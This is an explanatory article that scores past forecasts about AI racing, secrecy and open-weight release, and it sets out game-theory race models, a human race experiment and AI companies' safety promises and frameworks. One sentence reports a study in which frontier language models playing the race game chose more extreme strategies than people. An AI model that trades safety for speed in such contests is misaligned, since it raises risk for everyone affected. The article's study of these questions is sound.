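# Predictions about racing, secrecy and open release in AI development, and how they turned out

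## What was forecast, and how it can be scored

Since the early 2010s, researchers, company founders, investors and officials have publicly predicted how artificial intelligence (AI) would develop, including whether companies and countries would race or cooperate, whether laboratories would keep publishing their research, whether developers would give their best systems away, and whether China would overtake the United States. Some of the dates they named have passed. Comparing the forecasts with events is useful because company strategy and AI policy both depend on guesses about what rivals will do next.

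Most of the forecasts involve race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster or spend less on safety because rivals might get ahead.

### Models, weights and developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The date matters because the frontier moves quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model at its release in March 2023, when it scored 126 on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone could download, scored 152 in April 2026.

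Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through a network and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. This takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model.

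An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, while outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closed when it launched on 23 October 2026 and became open-weight later. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), published on launch day, noted that the model ran only on Moonshot's paid service and that full weights were promised by 4 November. Until the weights came out, Moonshot could refuse a customer or withdraw the model altogether, but afterwards it could no longer deny the model to anyone who had a copy.

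"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. "Open-weight" describes individual models rather than companies. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as open-weight and its GPT-5 models as closed, and Alibaba has also released both kinds. Developers never release some models, so public rankings can understate what a developer has. Even when a model's weights are private, a rival can acquire some of its abilities by training another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

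Three American companies, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), lead AI development in December 2026. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) calls the frontier "a three-lab race". The three companies' best models are closed. The other large American developers are Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi, and most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. According to Mozilla, the top four models on a widely used index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open.

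### Four documents that recur

A handful of texts come up again and again in arguments about AI competition.

- The Charter that OpenAI published in 2018 is a short statement of how the company would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.
- *AI Superpowers* (2018) is a book by Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China; Pressman and Chandler (2018), in *How China’s Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, summed up its claim as China overtaking the United States within a decade.
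- In a series of essays from June 2024, Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, a former OpenAI employee, forecast AGI around 2027, a race with China and the entry of the US government.
- Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, narrated the arrival of superhuman AI step by step, with one fictional American company in the lead and a Chinese one close behind.

### Forecasts, conditions and warnings

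These texts mix several kinds of statement, and the same evidence bears on each kind differently.

A dated forecast is the simplest to score. Aschenbrenner wrote that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project", so the deadline is the end of 2028. The forecast has come true if the US government has nationalized AGI development by then, meaning that it has taken ownership or direct command. It has failed if private companies are still in charge at the start of 2029 and the government is only a customer or a regulator. The words "some form of" make intermediate cases hard to score, since a supporter could call a large military contract a project.

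A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. Lee made one in *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion from October 2018. His case for China rested on the view that AI had entered an age of implementation, in which data and ordinary engineers counted for more than brilliant scientists. But he said the United States would probably lead if another disruptive technology made some kind of learning dramatically better. Such a breakthrough would count for the forecast if American companies were ahead in it, and against the forecast if Chinese companies were. It is hard to decide whether the condition has been met, because some readers will see large language models as a new technology and others will see them as deep learning applied on a larger scale.

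Warnings are harder still to score, because the people who give them hope to be wrong. In the Charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the final stage of work towards AGI might turn into "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If such a race happens, the warning was sound, but if it never does, the danger may have been imaginary or people may have heeded the warning. OpenAI tied the warning to a promise that it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and start helping it. That promise needs checking against what OpenAI later did, including what Euronews (2026) described in April as its decision to no longer step aside. The Charter also contains an ordinary forecast, with no date, that safety and security concerns would reduce how much OpenAI published.

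*AI 2027* is an unusual case because it is a story with two endings. It states that it is not a recommendation and that its goal is predictive accuracy, so its claims can be scored. But Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates (the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of having arrived) were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be unlikely, so scoring the title as a flat prediction of AGI in 2027 would test a claim they did not make.

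### Five verdicts

Five labels cover the possible results of comparing a forecast with events up to December 2026.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | The event happened, within any period the forecaster gave, on an ordinary reading of the words. |
| Partly borne out | The direction was right, but a stated element such as the size, the date or the actor was wrong; or some of several separate claims came true. |
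| Not borne out | The period ended without the event, or events went clearly the other way. |
| Not yet due | The deadline lies after December 2026 and the outcome is still open. |
| Cannot be scored | The condition was never met, the wording fits almost any outcome, the evidence is hidden, or the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise. |

Scoring undated forecasts is slightly unfair, because they can come true at any time but have no deadline by which they strictly fail. It is reasonable to use a period implied by the context, such as a book about the coming decade, and to leave the forecast unscored if there is none.

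### Probabilities and the Brier score

Some forecasters attach a probability to a prediction, and then a finer measure is available. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), at a time when meteorologists had been arguing for half a century about how to tell a good forecast from a bad one. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, take the stated probability $p$, let the outcome $o$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and compute

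$$(p - o)^2.$$

A forecaster's Brier score is the average of their scores on all the questions. A forecast of 70% scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.49$ if it does not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

Because the errors are squared, forecasters can expect to score best by stating the probability they believe. Suppose the true chance is 70%. Over many such questions, a forecaster who says 70% will average $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. One who exaggerates to 90% will average $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$, which is no better than always answering 50%.

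A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should still fail to happen three times in ten. Most writers on AI competition also gave no numbers. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which could mean 30% or 70%. If AGI does not arrive by then, the Brier score is 0.09 on the first reading and 0.49 on the second. Claims this vague can be judged only in words.

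### Measuring a lead in months

To score forecasts about who is ahead, people usually measure the lag, which is the time between the leader first reaching a given test score and a follower reaching the same score.

| Date | Leader's best score | Follower's best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 60 | 45 |
| 1 June | 70 | 45 |
| 1 July | 70 | 60 |
| 1 December | 70 | 70 |

The leader reached a score of 60 on 1 March and the follower on 1 July, so the lag at that score is four months. At a score of 70, the lag is six months, from 1 June to 1 December. The follower fell further behind even though its score rose by 25 points over the year.

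A second method measures the lag from today back to the date when the leader reached the follower's current best score. On 1 October in the invented case, the follower's best score is still 60, which the leader had reached seven months before. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives both measures for real models. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had matched its score 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, with no change in either model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release and 177 days behind on 3 December, two days later.

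The distinction matters when a forecast gives a figure. *AI 2027* put China's leading company about six months behind the best American models in mid-2026, and a critic and a defender could each choose the method that suits them. The result also depends on the test used. The estimates listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* since October 2025 range from about three months to about seven.

### Where retrospective scoring goes wrong

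Vague wording is the biggest obstacle to scoring a forecast, and it can be unintentional. The annual State of AI Report, published by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with predictions and grades them a year later. In 2025 it predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard". Its explanatory page, *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, required first place on a broad ranking and added: "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on a ranking for web development alone. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* graded the prediction a hit, while noting that the result showed no overall lead. That grade fits the wording of the original prediction but not the stricter test on the explanatory page.

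Scoring can also overlook the cause that a forecast gave. In 2018 the same publication predicted that a major research institution would withhold key work "due to geopolitical concerns". It counted this as a hit partly because OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 the next year. But OpenAI's stated concern was that people would misuse the model to produce deceptive text, so a fairer grade would be "partly borne out".

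A forecasting record also depends on which predictions people choose to remember. In his October 2026 announcement, Benaich recalled three past predictions, all of which had come true. But by the State of AI Report's count, the complete record is 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 graded forecasts, or 48% fully right. Publishing the misses is commendable, since few forecasters do it. Critics select too, and a list of a rival camp's worst predictions proves as little as a list of one's own best. Even a complete hit rate means little without some idea of how hard the questions were, since a forecaster can score well, but uninformatively, by always predicting that nothing unusual will happen.

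Hindsight affects how people read a forecast as well as which forecasts they choose. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That did not happen, and the prediction was recorded as a miss. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, and the prediction began to look prescient. It was right about the direction but wrong about the timing, which readers today can easily forget.

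Numerical forecasts are easier to score, but scoring them still takes more judgement than one might expect. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75% on new data. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% from the start, and taking the median would have given 84%. They published those results too and explained why they trusted them less. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on whether it was compared with their model or with an erroneous graph they had drawn from it. Other predictions could be scored without such judgement. For example, they had predicted a score of 85% on a standard programming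 test by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%.

Careful wording cannot solve the problem of missing counterfactuals. Anyone who says that a warning prevented a race, or that a policy slowed a rival, is comparing the world with one that nobody observed. The closest substitutes are similar cases without the warning or policy, and documents from the time in which decision-makers gave their reasons. Both are weak evidence, the second because people have motives for giving the reasons they do. A forecast may also help cause what it predicts, as critics say of talk about an AI arms race. In that case, its coming true is poor evidence that the forecaster understood the world beforehand.

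## Why competitors were expected to cut corners on safety

Safety work takes time, staff and compute that a developer could use to make its models more capable. If the first developer to reach some milestone gains a large reward, every developer has a reason to do less safety work than it would without rivals. Most warnings about race dynamics, including the one in OpenAI's Charter, rest on this argument. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave it an early mathematical form. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

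### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk of disaster.

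Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with $e = 0$ does not care who wins, while a team with $e = 1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. The clearest case is when every team knows the others' capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by $d$ and picks a safety level $s$. The second team can respond in two ways.

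- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI then works with probability $s$, so the second team gets $s(1 - e)$ on average.
- It can undercut the leader. To make up for its lower capability, it has to set its own safety just below $s - d$. Its AI then works with a probability just below $s - d$, which is also its average payoff.

Undercutting does not pay as long as

$$s(1 - e) \ge s - d, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad s \le \frac{d}{e}.$$

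The leader wants $s$ to be as high as possible, because $s$ is its own chance of success. It therefore chooses $s = d/e$, or full safety if $d/e$ is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula with a short verbal explanation instead of the algebra. Lower safety levels are also stable if the leader expects the second team to take more risk than is in that team's own interest, so $d/e$ is the most cautious of the stable outcomes.

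If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses $s = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team gets $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ if it accepts defeat. To undercut the leader, it has to set its safety just below $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$, which gives it a payoff just below 0.2, so it gains nothing. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.5, the second team would have undercut it, because losing would have given it 0.25 and undercutting almost 0.3.

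If enmity rises to 1, the leader chooses $s = 0.2$ and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, although nobody's skill has changed. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader would need a lead of 0.5 before it would take full precautions. The danger therefore comes from close races between teams that badly want to win, because a team with a comfortable lead can be careful.

### More teams and more information

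To get an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$. When $\mu$ is large, skill mostly decides the race, but when it is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilled rival by taking risks. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for three sets of values.

| Teams | Enmity | $\mu$ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
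|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With more teams, the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader, and each team is less likely to win without taking risks. The one exception is that extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu = 5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

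Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Such a team can only assume that it has the same chance of winning as any other. Cutting safety a little would make it win slightly more often, but would also make its AI more dangerous in all the cases where it was going to win anyway. With $n$ teams, the two effects balance at $s = \mu/(en)$. Once teams know the ranking, a leader with a close rival has a definite reason to cut safety. The paper also reports that full information can be safer than private information when enmity and $\mu$ are both low, as the bottom row of the table shows.

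In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams knew little about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Developers can now judge roughly where they stand from public test scores, although they can't fully account for rivals' unreleased models. If the 2013 model of the race is right, this knowledge has made the race more dangerous.

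### Rivals who can watch and respond

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. Real developers revise their plans all the time, and some say they would slow down if their competitors did too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

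In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that develop a dangerous technology until they stop permanently. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the date when further progress would not be worth the risk even to a firm whose rival stood still. If news of a stop travels slowly, it also becomes possible that neither firm ever stops, which makes disaster certain. When each firm thinks it likely that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, the only equilibrium is for both to race to disaster.

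In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping need not be permanent. Each of two firms can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research does.

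The result depends on how the average danger of racing, $\lambda$, compares with the profits from progress. A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ as its own capability increases and shrink at rate $\beta$ as its rival's capability increases.

- If $\lambda$ is below $(1 - g)(\alpha - \beta)$, the firms race, and lasting restraint is impossible.
- If $\lambda$ lies between that value and $(1 - g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
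- If $\lambda$ is above $(1 - g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

In one of their examples, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. Both firms would be better off pacing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This small difference is enough to keep the race going. Two firms in identical circumstances can end up racing or pacing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

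Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress. Suppose two rival firms have both slowed to a fraction $g$ of full speed, and each sees the other's new models only when they are released, after a delay of $L$. A firm that secretly returns to full speed gains a lead worth $L(1 - g)$ of full-speed work before its rival can notice. With a six-month delay and $g = 0.5$, that lead is three months. When the danger is moderate, firms keep to the slower pace only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators monitor their internal models.

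This seems to contradict the 2013 result that information is dangerous, but the effect of information depends on whether the players choose once or repeatedly. Teams that choose once can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to catch a rival that speeds up, and the threat of a response may deter the rival from trying. AI developers today mostly choose repeatedly, but they would be closer to choosing once if one of them were about to gain a lead that nobody could reverse. Even with repeated choices, more transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection can tempt a firm to wait until it sees its rival stop first.

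### How much of the speed comes from the prize

A developer in a race might go too fast because it wants the prize for being first and because it ignores most of the harm that a disaster would do to its rivals. The economist Li Gan tried to separate these two reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable, while the share for safety research stays at 5%. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all of them. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

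| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three companies, speed matters half as much for the prize | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
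| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan explains the difference between racing and the common rule by asking how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a company accepted it. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.25 percentage points in the cumulative hazard is enough, because waiting only delays profits. A racing company requires a cut of about 8.25 points: 0.25 for the same delay in profits, 0.5 because the company counts only a third of the harm, and 7.5 because of the contest for the prize.

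The contest for the prize therefore looks like the main cause of the extra risk, but its share depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If he first makes each company count all the harm its own research adds, the contest accounts for 39% of the gap. The two shares average 65%. If he starts from a catastrophe risk of 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and ignoring the harm to others becomes the larger cause.

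The top row of the table is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend 50% of their compute on capability research. The other rows show what would follow if that scenario were right, but they are not evidence that it is. With a period shorter than about 13 months, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race.

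Some of the qualitative results are more useful than the numbers. If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the safety benefit it would get if all three complied. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, but the companies respond by racing harder. For the same reason, Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, would not slow the race. If companies published every research finding immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead.

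In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors, using a different model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt it just as much if it dropped out. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the research also found that a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too, and that giving firms more resources can make them safer when there are few of them. Gan is less hopeful that one firm's caution will spread. In his model, rivals respond to a small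 slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is large compared with what each company would keep anyway.

### An experiment with people

These results all follow from assumptions about how rational competitors behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

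In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the winner's share of unsafe choices, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

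In a nine-round race, which was the average length, two players who always chose the safe option would tie and earn 59 points each. Two who always chose the unsafe option would each earn about 61 points on average in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. In the two riskier groups, players would therefore do much better if both played safe. Yet participants in each of those groups chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the 10% group.

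Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They found no difference (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations). They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. The 10% group, which they added later, behaved less safely than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

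The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after these predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In the simpler version of the analysis, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to choose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is much weaker, and "falling behind drives unsafe development" is too strong a summary of the data. In the most detailed version, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter when both players had just played safe ($p = 0.048$). The result was weaker when first-round choices were left out ($p = 0.11$), and the estimated effect was in the opposite direction after a player's own unsafe choice.

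The experiment also differs from the models in that a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the models are about a disaster that hits everyone. Every participant had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved with less competition. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), ran the race with frontier language models as players and reported that they used more extreme strategies than people had.

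### Objections to the models

A common objection is that a race with a single decision is unrealistic. Fudenberg and Koh largely accept this in their papers. They conclude that repeated choices make restraint possible but not guaranteed, and only if the danger is large enough compared with the profits and competitors can see what their rivals are doing.

Another objection is that AI may have no single winner. In the 2013 model, one team gets everything that matters. At present three companies share the frontier, and customers can switch when a better model comes out. Companies should cut fewer corners when the winner doesn't take everything, and in Gan's calculation halving the importance of speed lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Those who worry about racing can reply that the past few years are a poor guide to the final stage. If the first company with AI that automates AI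 research could pull far ahead of everyone else, the contest would become winner-take-all when the danger was greatest. Nobody has yet observed such a stage, so this disagreement is unresolved.

The 2013 model also treats safety purely as a disadvantage, and critics have pointed out that safety can attract customers. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, argued that teams would need at least some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a version of this argument. A travel agency, for example, loses business if its chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, so it will pay for a more reliable one. In the model, competition between such firms generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The company that supplies the underlying AI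 model may still invest too little, because much of the benefit goes to its customers.

Tsoy limits the argument to everyday errors and excludes catastrophes. Customers can leave a supplier whose chatbot makes mistakes, but they cannot punish a supplier after a disaster that ruins everyone, or easily tell in advance which supplier is most likely to cause one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the 2013 model, notes that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster of this kind, which affects all firms equally. The market should therefore reward the safety that users notice much more than the prevention of disasters, which is the kind of safety the race models address.

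Developers have taken some precautions against severe risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025. Several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This counts against the most extreme prediction, that competitors would take no precautions, but they may still take fewer than they would without rivals.

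### Expectations that can be tested

The central forecast is that racing makes an AI disaster more likely. It cannot be scored because it depends on what would have happened without a race. But the models also imply predictions about how developers behave before any disaster, and these are easier to check.

| Expectation | Model | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cut safety work most when a rival is close. | Armstrong and colleagues | Developers in close races test their models as thoroughly as those with a wide lead. |
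| More competitors means a smaller share of resources for safety. | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The share holds steady or grows as new companies join. |
| When the danger is high enough, developers favour a slowdown that includes their rivals. | Fudenberg and Koh | Developers who think the danger is high oppose even a verified slowdown that includes everyone. |
| Restraint lasts longer when rivals can see each other's unreleased models. | Fudenberg and Koh | Companies keep to a slowdown for years while hiding their progress. |
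| Safety rules that leave speed free lead to faster development. | Gan | Companies under stricter safety rules do not move compute into capability research. |
| Competition between firms that use AI raises spending against everyday errors. | Tsoy | Firms with many competitors tolerate more errors than firms with few. |

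## Cooperation among AI companies: promises and conduct

Companies and campaigners have tried several ways to keep competition from eroding safety. OpenAI promised to step aside for a rival, Anthropic said it did not want to speed up the field, thousands of researchers asked for a pause, and most of the large developers wrote rules requiring safeguards for new models. These measures matter only if companies stick to them when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

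### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI made the most drastic promise in its 2018 Charter, committing to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

A close runner-up that drops out gives the leader time for precautions. OpenAI's promise to drop out was weak because OpenAI alone would judge whether the condition held. It would have to conclude that another company was ahead, would probably succeed within two years, and had good enough values and safety practices. A developer that considers itself the most careful, or the closest to AGI, will never conclude all three.

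OpenAI never announced that a rival had met the Charter's condition. It came closest to joining one in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and approached Anthropic about a merger. Anthropic declined, and Altman returned within days. As far as is publicly known, the board was trying to solve a leadership crisis, not applying the Charter.

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles that omitted the promise in its Charter. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This would be a joint slowdown in which OpenAI remained a competitor. The Charter had also made a commitment and specified what would trigger it, whereas Altman only stated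 an expectation and specified no trigger.

Altman promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but gave no reason for leaving the clause out. He did note that OpenAI had become a much larger force in the world. Size may be part of the explanation, since a small laboratory can offer to merge into someone else's project more easily than a company with large investors and many customers. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had not clearly withdrawn the promise. The clause had no visible effect on the race, and it cannot be scored as a conditional forecast of OpenAI's behaviour because nobody established that its condition held.

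### Anthropic and the frontier

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that a company had to build very capable models to learn how to make them safe, which opened them to the criticism that they were adding another competitor. In a March 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic responded that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and generally did not publish research that would. Some early supporters believed the company had gone further and ruled out releasing anything much better than its rivals' best models.

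Anthropic also had a strong reason to be first. In a fundraising document reported by TechCrunch in April 2023, the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it advertised as better than GPT-4 on most common tests. By 2026 it was one of the three companies with the most capable models.

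Contrary to expectation, Anthropic did not stay behind the frontier. Its written statement is harder to judge because it was about the speed of the whole field. Anthropic's defenders can argue that OpenAI and Google would have moved just as fast without it, but that claim cannot be tested.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

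The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every important developer so that no participant would fall behind. During the pause, developers would agree on safety protocols for outside experts to audit. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, the signatories said, governments should impose a moratorium.

No leading developer paused and no government stepped in. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, the successor to its existing models, and Musk launched xAI in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time, but he criticized the letter and did not agree to a pause.

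The letter was a request rather than a forecast, so its failure does not by itself prove anyone wrong. But its plan required companies willing to stop together or governments willing to make them, and neither proved willing. Developers have since become more willing to discuss the idea. Hassabis and Amodei expressed conditional support in January 2026, and Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking about the possible benefits of slowing or pausing. Axios also quoted a caution that the companies have economic reasons to advertise how capable their models are.

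### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and agreeing on good practice. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum could ease a race a little, because a company loses less by running an expensive safety test if its rivals run the same one. Warnings about a dangerous capability can also reach everyone sooner. In March 2025 the members announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

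The forum's founders expected that competitors could cooperate on safety research, and they were right. They did not promise to slow down. An agreement between competitors to hold back products might violate antitrust law, so the forum has a reason to limit itself to research and information.

The forum's budget is tiny by industry standards. Its safety research fund began in 2023 with just over $10 million. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

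### Safety frameworks

Company safety frameworks came closer to limiting speed. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It described levels of dangerous capability in advance and set required safeguards for each. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Such a rule makes a company's speed depend on how quickly it can prepare its safeguards.

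Anthropic hoped that its rivals would copy the policy, and several did. OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set beforehand. According to GovAI, the frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

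Frameworks spread, as predicted, but over the same period two of the three leading companies made their promises depend on what their rivals did.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

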